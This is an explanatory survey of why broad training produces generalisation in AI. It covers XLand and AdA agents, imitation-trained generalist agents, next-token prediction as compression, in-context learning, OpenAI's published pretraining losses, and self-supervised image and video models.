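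AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the generator. To compare it with people, the researchers had 100 players practise on 23 tasks, then try 30 that the researchers had designed by hand. AdA's median score rose with the number of attempts about as steeply as the players' did, or more steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

That speed came after 100 billion steps of training, equivalent to more than a century of continuous play. By Chollet's definition, this makes AdA much less intelligent than its learning curves suggest, although people also bring years of experience with objects to the task. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving at about the thirteenth, but those trained on up to 24 attempts with a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour.

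### Agents that learn from recordings

Trial and error is slow and expensive with real robots, and some tasks have no simulator. Many "generalist" agents learn instead by imitating recorded behaviour. These agents show how many skills one network can hold, but they are weaker evidence about what training on reward produces.

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that learned from recordings of Atari games, simulated and real robots, and 3D worlds, as well as captioned images. The researchers kept four tasks out of its training data: swinging up a pole, an assembly task for a robot arm, collecting apples in a set order, and Atari boxing. They then fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task before testing it.

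*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) took a similar approach to Atari games. The recordings came from agents that had each learned one game from reward, and they ranged from beginners' mistakes to expert play. The network learned to predict the next item in a sequence of screens, expected returns, actions and rewards, which is nearly the same objective as a language model's.

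Plain imitation would reproduce the mistakes along with the good moves. When it plays, the network therefore first picks a target return R, using a score that favours high but plausible values:

score(R) = log P(R) + 10 × (R − R_low) ÷ (R_high − R_low)

P(R) is the probability the network assigns to that return, and R_low and R_high are the ends of the range. The network then chooses an action that would be likely in a recording with that return. Across 41 games, it averaged 126% of the human score, compared with 101% for the recordings. It did better than networks that had learned the games together from reward, but worse than specialists trained on single games.

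Lee and colleagues held back five games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and fine-tuned the network, a decision transformer, on 1% of the recordings for each. It did better than the other methods they tried, and every method that had first trained on the 41 games beat an agent that learned the new games from scratch. This is a fair test of transfer for one algorithm, CQL, because the comparison includes CQL both with and without the earlier training. The main comparison doesn't include a decision transformer without that training, so the network's lead may partly reflect a better algorithm. Lee and colleagues also left open whether such a network could play a new game without fine-tuning.

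*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's method to robot arms. The agent learned 253 tasks with two simulated and three real kinds of robot. It, too, needed examples of a new task before it could learn it, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for a new real-world task. The agent then practised the task, and the researchers used recordings of its practice to help train the next version.

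### Agents built on language models

Other agents start with a language model. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for 3D virtual worlds that builds on Google's Gemini. Such an agent may already know from text that an axe cuts wood and that a fire needs fuel. If it does well in an unfamiliar game, the reason could be its training in other games, the language model, or both. Zhu points out that text is full of actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict text may also learn something about how to act.

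Researchers would need at least two controls to separate the effect of language pretraining from that of training in games. They could give the same game training to a network with random weights, and test the language model without that training. *A Generalist Agent* provides a hint about the effect of pretraining. It compared versions of Gato with different pretraining data and concluded that training on captioning images or answering questions about them could help with a new control task.

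*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) reports on robot agents that use language models and refine a shared set of skills through experience. On the RoboTwin benchmark, the agent using the model Astra succeeded on tasks absent from that experience 82.5% of the time at the first stage of refinement and 88.5% at the third, so the later refinement accounts for only a small part of its success. On harder tasks that combine several skills, Astra improved from 30% to 43.75%, while Gemini fell from 23.75% to 21.25% under the same procedure. How much an agent gains from experience evidently depends on the model it starts with. Even on combined tasks that had been part of their experience, none of the three agents in one set of tests succeeded more than 15% of the time.

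### Tasks the generator would not produce

The same program generates both the training tasks and the new XLand tasks, so success on the new ones shows that the agent can handle a broad range of the tasks that program produces. To test the agent beyond that range, Stooke and colleagues designed 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the agent would normally encounter.

In one task, the target was on a ledge with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it in place with a gadget, and walked up. The researchers thought the throwing could be a general habit for situations in which the agent doesn't know what to do, rather than planning. The agent failed tasks that required several ramps. When the target was across a chasm, the agent fell in and could not get out, because training worlds had no inescapable pits.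 It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player would follow it anywhere.

AdA had a similar gap. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In all these cases, training gave the agent little or no reason to learn the missing skill, just as agents in CoinRun had no reason to look for a coin that was always on the right.

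Broad training still made some of these skills easier to learn. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the XLand agent on some of the hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes of computing. They compared average scores with the theoretical maximum, which even a perfect player could not quite reach.

| Agent | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
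| XLand agent, no practice on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent, fine-tuned for 100 million steps | 77% |

The fine-tuned agent learned to lead the other player to the right floor. An agent starting from scratch might have learned these tasks with more time, so the result shows that the fine-tuned agent learned faster, but not that it could reach a higher level of performance.

*Kinetix* (2024) found the same pattern in computer-generated 2D physics puzzles. After five billion training steps on random levels, the agent could not solve difficult versions of two standard tests in which a simulated body has to hop or walk. Fine-tuning made it competent at both, while agents trained from scratch did not succeed consistently. Broad training usually helped on other new levels too, but on one, where the agent had to steer past large obstacles with thrusters, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly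 than one trained from scratch.

The quality of the generator matters as well as its size. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained simulated racing drones on generated tracks and tested them on new ones, including four human-designed tracks. Restricting the generator to varied tracks that a drone could fly gave 2.05 times the performance of sampling tracks uniformly. Drones that trained on one track memorised a single path. On a different track, one of them turned the wrong way after the first gate because that turn was correct on its training track.

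Even the most distant of these tests keeps the same controls, physics and kind of goal. An XLand agent receives its goal in a small formal language of shapes, colours and relations, so nobody could ask it to translate a sentence. Developers would have to program a richer world to widen the agent's range, whereas existing text already describes a far greater variety of tasks than any of these generators can produce.

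## Why does next-token prediction produce broad ability?

Text on the web includes sums, translations, legal arguments, chess games and exam answers, and a language model lowers its loss by predicting any of them better. The objective is a single number, but improving it calls for many different abilities. For a text of T tokens, the total loss is:

L = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), summed over every position t

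Here p is the probability the model assigns to token x_t given the tokens before it. L divided by T is the cross-entropy loss, the per-token average that pretraining lowers.

### The loss as the size of a compressed file

Arithmetic coding, a standard method, uses a model's predictions to compress text into a file. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It keeps the stretch of the token that actually came first, divides that among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gave the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final stretch has a length of 1/64. The file stores a number inside that stretch, which takes about −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits. To decompress the file, a program runs the same model and at each step picks the token whose stretch contains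 the number. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that the file is at most two bits longer than L, however long the text.

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed several texts this way with the Qwen3 language models and compared the results with those of two ordinary compression programs. The figures are in bits per byte, and uncompressed text takes 8.

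| Compressor | News from 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.80 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.66 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 0.60 | 1.87 |

The news articles appeared about a year after the models, so the models could not have memorised them. James Joyce's novel, written in an invented language, is harder for all five. The language models lose much more of their advantage on it because it resembles little else that people have written.

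These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. The smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, and Greene estimates that, once the model is counted, it would beat zstd only on a collection of news larger than about 2.88 gigabytes. Another method avoids sending the weights by having the sender and receiver start with identical random networks and train them in step. The sender compresses each new piece of text before both networks learn from it. The length of the file is then the sum of the losses over all of training, plus the small fixed length of the program. A network that learns quickly produces a shorter file, so this method favors something close to Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skills.

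### Why the loss rewards arithmetic

If each digit in the text "17 times 24 is 408" is a token, a model that guesses the three digits of the answer at random gives each a probability of 10%, so its loss on them is 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits. A model that multiplies and gives each correct digit a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.04 bits on them.

A model can get better at predicting the answer to 17 × 24 before it has learned to multiply. If it has learned only that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 4 ends in 8, its loss on the last digit is 3.3 bits lower than if it guessed all ten digits equally. Estimating the answer as roughly 20 × 20 lowers its loss on the first digit. Because each partial improvement lowers the loss, gradient training can learn multiplication gradually.

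Memorising the answers would also lower the loss. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large network could store all their products. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and many will never appear in the training text. A network that has learned a method of multiplication can multiply these too, with far fewer weights than a full table would need.

How strongly training favours an ability depends on how much the ability improves predictions and how often it helps. If one token in a million is a digit in the answer to an arithmetic problem, predicting those digits perfectly instead of guessing at random lowers the average loss by only about 3 millionths of a bit per token. Grammar helps with nearly every sentence, so a model will probably learn it long before multiplication, and will probably learn rarely useful abilities only with a lot of data and a large enough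 network.

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict text completely. Mazor and colleagues write the expected loss as:

expected loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

H(D) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. KL(D ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's errors. Training can reduce only the divergence, and as the model learns the common patterns, a larger share of the remaining divergence comes from rare or difficult ones.

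### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested how many abilities a model would pick up from next-token prediction. They trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, on the text of about eight million web pages, then gave it tasks it had not been specifically trained for. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web often write this before a summary.

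GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. It matched or beat three of the four systems it was compared with, even though those systems had trained on the test's roughly 127,000 example questions. Its other results were much weaker. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 11.5 in French-to-English translation on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations, while the best system that had also learned without translated examples scored 33.5. But GPT-2's training data contained only about 10 megabytes of French, because the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages.

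Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next token. It did better when its input contained examples of the task, even though its weights stayed fixed. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several dozen.

Arithmetic is a useful check on whether a model has only memorised its training text. With examples in the input, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions, 80% of the three-digit ones, and 29% of the two-digit multiplications. A version with 13 billion weights solved only about half of the two-digit additions. The researchers searched the training text for the test's 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. Many of its mistakes looked like a failure to carry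 a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. Today's models are far better at all these tasks, but the experiments matter historically because they showed that next-token prediction alone could produce such a range of abilities.

### In-context learning as working out the task

GPT-3's improvement with examples follows naturally from its objective. A web page might be a dictionary, a quiz or a price list, and a model predicts the rest of the page better if it can work out which. An ideal predictor would consider every possibility:

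P(next token) = Σ P(task | text so far) × P(next token | task, text so far), summed over every task

Suppose a page lists "sea – mer", "dog – chien" and "bread –". Before reading the first pair, a model might assign a 1% chance that the page is a list of French translations and a 99% chance that it is a list of loosely related words. If "mer" has a probability of 50% in a translation list and 0.1% in a list of related words, reading it raises the chance of a translation list from 1% to about 83%. If "chien" has the same probabilities, the chance rises above 99.9%, and the model should predict "pain".

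Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They generated artificial documents, each with its own hidden pattern, and trained small networks to predict the next token. The networks learned to infer the pattern from a few examples, even though the training documents did not join examples together in the same way.

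On this account, examples might only help a model recognise a task it already knows. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, 12 models, including GPT-3, did almost as well on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples had evidently helped mostly by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text. But this works only if the model already knows the task, such as sentiment classification, so we can't tell from these results whether a model can also learn an unfamiliar task from its input.

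### How many tasks does a model need?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw a series of examples, each made up of eight random numbers, x, and an answer:

y = w · x + noise

From these examples, the model had to predict the answer for the next x. The researchers trained models on fixed collections of tasks of different sizes, then tested them on new values of w.

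A model can solve the training tasks by memorizing every w in the collection and working out which one fits the examples. It can also estimate w from the examples alone with a general method such as ridge regression, which works equally well for a w outside the collection. When the collection was small, the models behaved as if they had memorized it and did badly on new tasks. Above a threshold of roughly 2¹⁴ (16,000) tasks, they behaved much like ridge regression and solved new tasks nearly as well as the best possible method. Further training moved models below the threshold closer to memorization and models above it closer to the general method.

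Surprisingly, memorising the collection would have given a lower loss on the training tasks than the general solution did, even above the threshold. Something other than the objective must therefore have favoured the general solution, perhaps the difficulty of storing thousands of lists in a network of that size. The threshold applies only to this small problem, where the models minimised squared error on numbers, so we can infer little from it about how many tasks a language model needs. Still, the pattern resembles the one in CoinRun, where agents needed thousands of levels before their skill carried over to new ones.

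The arrangement of the training data matters, as well as the number of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. In the basic version, every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels and ignore the examples. The researchers then tested the network on new characters with arbitrary labels, so it could label the ninth image correctly only by using the examples.

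The networks learned to use the examples when the training data had certain features, most importantly "burstiness", meaning that the ninth character had often appeared several times among the first eight. Many different characters, variation in how each one looked, and labels that changed between sequences also helped. Ordinary text has similar features. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, and the meaning of "bank" depends on the words around it.

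Networks that became good at using examples in their context usually became worse at recalling memorised labels. They did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn to use the examples even when trained on the same data. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, which also depends on the data and the architecture.

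### What the compression theorem proves

Language models make excellent compressors, but researchers who built text predictors out of compressors such as gzip got poor results. This difference seems surprising if prediction and compression are the same thing, because any good compressor might then contain a good language model. Mazor and colleagues published a theorem in October 2026 to explain the difference.

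The theorem concerns monotone compressors, which preserve order. If one text comes before another in dictionary order, its compressed version must also come first. The theorem has two parts:

1. From a language model whose expected loss is within δ bits of the minimum, one can build a monotone compressor whose files are on average within δ + 2 bits of the shortest possible.
2. From a monotone compressor that is within δ bits of the shortest possible, one can build a language model whose expected loss is within δ bits of the minimum.

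Both constructions run in time polynomial in the length of the text, and the two-bit gap applies to the whole text rather than to each token. The compressor in the first part uses arithmetic coding. For the second part, Mazor and colleagues imagine decompressing random bits. A text that compresses to n bits comes out with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, so texts that compress to short files are probable. Because the compressor preserves order, all texts that begin with the same words come from one unbroken range of random bits. A program can find the ends of each range by binary search and calculate the probability of each next token from the sizes of the ranges.

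Earlier attempts compared how much each possible next token would lengthen the compressed file, which introduces a small error at every token. For example, if a text consists of zeros and ones and 60% are zeros, a predictor that rounds both probabilities to one half loses about 0.03 bits per token, or about 290 bits over 10,000 tokens.

The order requirement matters because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Mazor and colleagues prove that if these functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, there are kinds of text on which an ordinary compressor is perfect while every practical language model has a large excess loss. For example, each text might be a long string of scrambled digits followed by the short secret number that generated them. A compressor can read the secret number at the end, store only that, and regenerate the rest. A language model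 has to predict the digits before it reaches the secret number, so they look random to it.

None of this requires the model to be intelligent in any wider sense. The theorem applies equally to text that contains only chess moves, and an excellent predictor of that text might be useless at everything else. The theorem also does not determine whether training will find a good model or what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so researchers have to find these out by measurement.

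### Do models with lower loss have more ability?

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well about 30 public language models compressed recent web text, computer code and mathematics papers with their average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so models that compressed the text into fewer bits scored higher, in a nearly linear relationship.

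The models came from many developers, so the relationship is unlikely to be peculiar to one family. The relationship does not prove that lower loss causes higher scores, because larger models with more training tend to do better on both. But loss also predicts how well models of different sizes learn multiple-choice tasks from examples, so size is not the whole explanation. The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because no benchmark score can exceed 100%.

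OpenAI has since published log-perplexities for its own models. Pachocki argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, and released the company's record as a first step, even though it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The record covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data, which they did not train on. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms instead of base 2, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits.

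*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, lists the main figures from Pachocki's post. The last column of this table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

| Loss | Model or ability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
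| About 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects | 50–51% |

The differences in loss look small because loss is averaged per token. Lowering it from 0.91 to 0.76 saves about 216 bits over a file of 1,000 tokens. Even a weak model can easily predict most tokens in a program, so much of the saving probably comes from a minority of tokens that are hard to predict without understanding what the program does.

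OpenAI observed most of the abilities in the table after it had the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for 0.68–0.70 is therefore extrapolated from a short record, without a theory that links particular losses to particular abilities.

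### The acceleration in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the later rate, compared with more than three years at the earlier one.

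That calculation assumes that the later rate will last, and there is a plausible reason why it might not. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated improvements all at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. The loss would then have fallen quickly for a while, even if research had progressed at a steady pace. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw's explanation fits the timing well, but gw presents it as the default explanation and does not claim to know that it is true.

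Other doubts concern the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. With a small test set, a model's loss may depend heavily on how well it handles a few unusual files. Testing every model on the same files reduces this problem, but can't show that the result would hold for other files.

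OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the record may not correct for this. Suppose two models both have a total loss of 300 on a file, but one tokenizer divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250. The models predict the file equally well, yet their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. If the newer tokenizer uses fewer tokens for code, GPT-4o and later models would look worse than they should compared with GPT-4. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed, but it would not explain a fall between two models that share a tokenizer. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, as Greene does, avoids the problem, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its results per byte.

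The test data also come from OpenAI's own codebase. If recent models trained on more code than older ones, their loss on code could fall without a similar improvement on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly addresses this concern, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and each had much the same relationship with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

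For these models, loss on code is a reasonable stand-in for loss on text in general. This may not be true of OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can run the same check on them. Ivanov's formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the index, but it uses release date as well as loss, because newer models tend to score higher than older ones with the same loss.

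## Does self-supervised learning on images and video generalise as far?

Photographs and videos are as plentiful as text, and a network can learn from them without human labels by matching or predicting their parts. These networks recognise objects, outline them and estimate distances very well. But most need some added training before they can do a particular task, whereas a language model often needs only an instruction.

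### Four ways to learn from pictures

The DINO family of networks, from Meta, learns by matching different views of one image. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe a version with 6.7 billion weights. Training repeats three steps:

1. A program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from an image.
2. A "student" network turns the crops into lists of numbers, called features. A "teacher" network does the same for the large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.
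3. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another crop of the same image.

If one crop shows a dog's head and another its back, the student can match them by responding to the fact that both belong to a dog. The two networks would also match perfectly if they gave the same output for every image, so the method includes safeguards that spread the features of different images apart. Another term in the loss trains the student to predict the teacher's features for patches (small squares of the image) that are hidden from the student.

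A masked autoencoder fills in the pixels of hidden image patches, and the loss measures how much its reconstruction differs from the original. BERT, an older language model, learned similarly by filling in blanked-out words.

The JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architecture) predicts only features. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a network on more than a million hours of internet video. Its loss, which counts only the hidden patches, is:

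loss = ‖P(E(x), positions) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with patches missing. The encoder E turns video into features, and the predictor P estimates the features of the missing patches from their positions and the features of x. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In a video of a ball rolling across a lawn, the path of the ball is predictable but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. A network that predicts pixels is penalised for every blade it gets wrong, while V-JEPA 2 can leave such details out of its features.

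Video generators such as Google's Veo do produce pixels. Most of them use diffusion, which adds random noise to real videos and trains the network to remove it. To make a new video, the network starts from noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a written prompt and sometimes a first frame. These generators therefore learn from text as well as video, which complicates comparison with DINO or V-JEPA.

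### How much added training does each task need?

In the tests below, the researchers froze the pretrained network and at most trained a separate component on top of it. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

| Task | Network | Result | Added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph (ImageNet) | DINOv3 | 88.4% correct | One linear layer |
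| Label every pixel (ADE20k) | DINOv3 | 55.9% overlap | One linear layer |
| Label every pixel (ADE20k) | DINOv3 | 63.0% overlap | A decoder with 927 million weights |
| Draw boxes around objects (COCO) | DINOv3 | Average precision of 66.1 | A detector with 100 million weights |
| Recognise actions from movement (Something-Something v2) | V-JEPA 2 | 77.3% correct | A four-layer classifier |
| Predict a cook's next action one second ahead (Epic-Kitchens-100) | V-JEPA 2 | Correct action among five guesses 39.7% of the time | A small classifier |

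The decoder's score of 63.0% equalled that of the best previous system on ADE20k, whose developers had fine-tuned the whole network. A single linear layer reached almost nine tenths of that score, so most of the necessary information must already have been in DINOv3's features. DINOv3's errors in estimating indoor depth with a linear layer were 37% smaller than those of SigLIP 2, a network that learned from captioned images. DINOv3 can also follow objects through a video with no added training. A program takes the outlines in the first frame and copies each label to the most similar patches in later frames.

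The test material was partly familiar to both networks, however. DINOv3 spent a tenth of its training batches on ImageNet pictures, and its other data included images chosen because they resembled selected datasets. V-JEPA 2 had trained on videos from Something-Something v2. Neither network had seen the labels, but these results are weaker evidence about unusual images than about common ones. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) tests DINOv3 on a more distant task, finding the parts of a picture that someone has altered. This required adding a small decoder and adjusting DINOv3 itself, either lightly or fully.

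What a network learns also depends on whether it trains on still images or video. Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3, which trains on images, and V-JEPA 2, which trains on video, with the same kind of classifier. On Something-Something v2, which requires an understanding of motion, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.4% and DINOv3 70.8%. On Kinetics-400, where most actions can be recognised from the objects in view, DINOv3 scored 88.2% and V-JEPA 2 84.3%.

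Even with the same images, an objective can improve one ability and harm another. As DINOv3 trained, its classification scores kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps it became worse at labelling pixels, and eventually fell below its early level. The features of unrelated patches had become too similar, probably because matching whole views does little to keep them distinct. Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with another term in the loss:

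Gram loss = ‖S Sᵀ − G Gᵀ‖²

Each row of S holds the student's features for one patch, and G holds the same features from an earlier version of the network. S Sᵀ gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The student can change its features as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. Pixel labelling improved within 10,000 steps, and classification changed little.

### Planning with a robot arm

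V-JEPA 2 can fill in missing parts of a video, but it cannot predict what a robot's movements would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm video. The recordings included the arm's position but no rewards or task descriptions. The predictor learned to forecast the next frame's features from earlier frames and the arm's movement.

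The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives a picture of the goal. It samples many possible movements, predicts the features each would lead to, and repeatedly refines those whose predictions come closest to the features of the goal picture. It then makes one movement, observes the result and plans again.

The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained by imitation on over a million recordings and then on the same collection of robot videos. The figures are averages over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

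| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Sixty-two hours is very little robot experience, so the pretraining on ordinary video probably helped a great deal, although the researchers did not report the same experiment with an untrained encoder. People also did some of the planning by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks, and they tried several camera positions before choosing one that worked. Assran and colleagues report that as sequences get longer, predictions become less accurate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

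They also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator they had fine-tuned on robot recordings. It never completed a pick-and-place task and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. This result favours predicting features over generating video, at least for planning. But the comparison covers only a few tasks in one laboratory, and nobody had previously reported controlling a robot with Cosmos, so a better method might narrow the gap.

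### Can vision do without captions?

For years, the vision networks that worked best with chatbots were trained on captioned images, using CLIP and similar methods. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that each picture matches its own caption better than other captions. Networks trained on images alone did worse at answering questions about pictures, but they had also trained on fewer and less varied images.

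Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, separated these two explanations. They trained some networks with CLIP on two billion captioned web images, and others with DINOv2 on the same images without the captions. Both kinds of network had between one and seven billion weights. They then connected each frozen network to the language model Llama 3, fine-tuned Llama on questions about images, and tested the combined system on 16 benchmarks covering general questions, knowledge, charts and text in images, and spatial detail.

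CLIP mostly stopped improving at about three billion weights, while the caption-free networks, called Web-DINO, kept improving and had a higher average score from five billion weights upwards. Larger Web-DINO networks did no better than small ones when trained only on the million or so images in ImageNet, so the gains from size depended on the varied web images. Masked autoencoders also improved with size, and did better than Web-DINO on charts and text but worse on other tasks.

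The largest Web-DINO also came close to the best public networks trained with captions, although it was trained on less than a fifth as many examples as the two SigLIP models.

| Network | Captions in training | Score, small images (224 pixels) | Score, larger images (378 or 384 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | No | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 54.8 | Not reported |
| SigLIP | Yes | 55.4 | 60.0 |
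| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 56.3 | 62.0 |

Web-DINO needed images 518 pixels wide to reach 59.9, so some gap remained at equal resolution. It also cannot classify images zero-shot, because it had no captions to learn names from. In these tests, Llama processed the questions and produced the answers, so the scores show only that a vision network can supply the necessary visual information without learning from captions.

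Web images also contain plenty of writing, so a network trained on them without captions still learns from things people have written. Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-weight Web-DINO on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score on charts and text rose from 26.8 to 40.4, while a CLIP network of the same size trained on all the images scored 36.1. Its score on general questions fell by about two points.

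### What image and video generators can do without retraining

Image generators resemble language models more closely because they can give an answer as a picture. In 2023, Bai and colleagues trained a model to continue sequences of images, much as a language model continues text. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) write in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* that such early models showed promise as they grew larger, but were less effective than methods that do not generate images.

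By 2025, video generators had become much more capable. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a first frame and written instructions for 62 kinds of task, and measured its performance on seven further tasks more systematically. In one task, they showed it a maze and asked it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one.

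Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. It counted the animals in a picture by lining them up, with up to 93% accuracy over ten attempts. It scored 0.77 on edge detection, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. It could complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but did worse than the 33% expected from guessing when the object was reflected or rotated.

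Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. A model that solved each maze on about one attempt in seven would also solve 78% of them within ten attempts, and someone would still have to pick out the correct video. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt, which changed Veo 3's success rate at completing symmetrical patterns by 40 to 64 percentage points. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that the scores are therefore a lower limit on the model's ability. That is reasonable, but this sensitivity to wording also makes the model hard to use for a new task.

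Some of these results may also be due to a language model. Veo's service uses one to rewrite prompts, and the researchers think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task from the images alone. The video model was therefore probably responsible for much of the performance on those tasks.

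Later tests were less favourable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) examined Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and concluded that the model was "not yet reliable" on its own. Veo 3 was better at keeping short scenes consistent than at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry or abstract logic. In *TiViBench* (2025), Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 generated routes that went through the walls of mazes, even when the prompt forbade it.

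*Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) scored Veo 3.1 at 66% and Sora 2 at 70% when judging by the final frame. Both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be correct, because they often reached the right ending by an impossible route. Realistic videos can hide such errors. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) gave Sora 2 Pro 85.5% for the visual quality of its working, but warns that smooth motion can give an illusion of reasoning.

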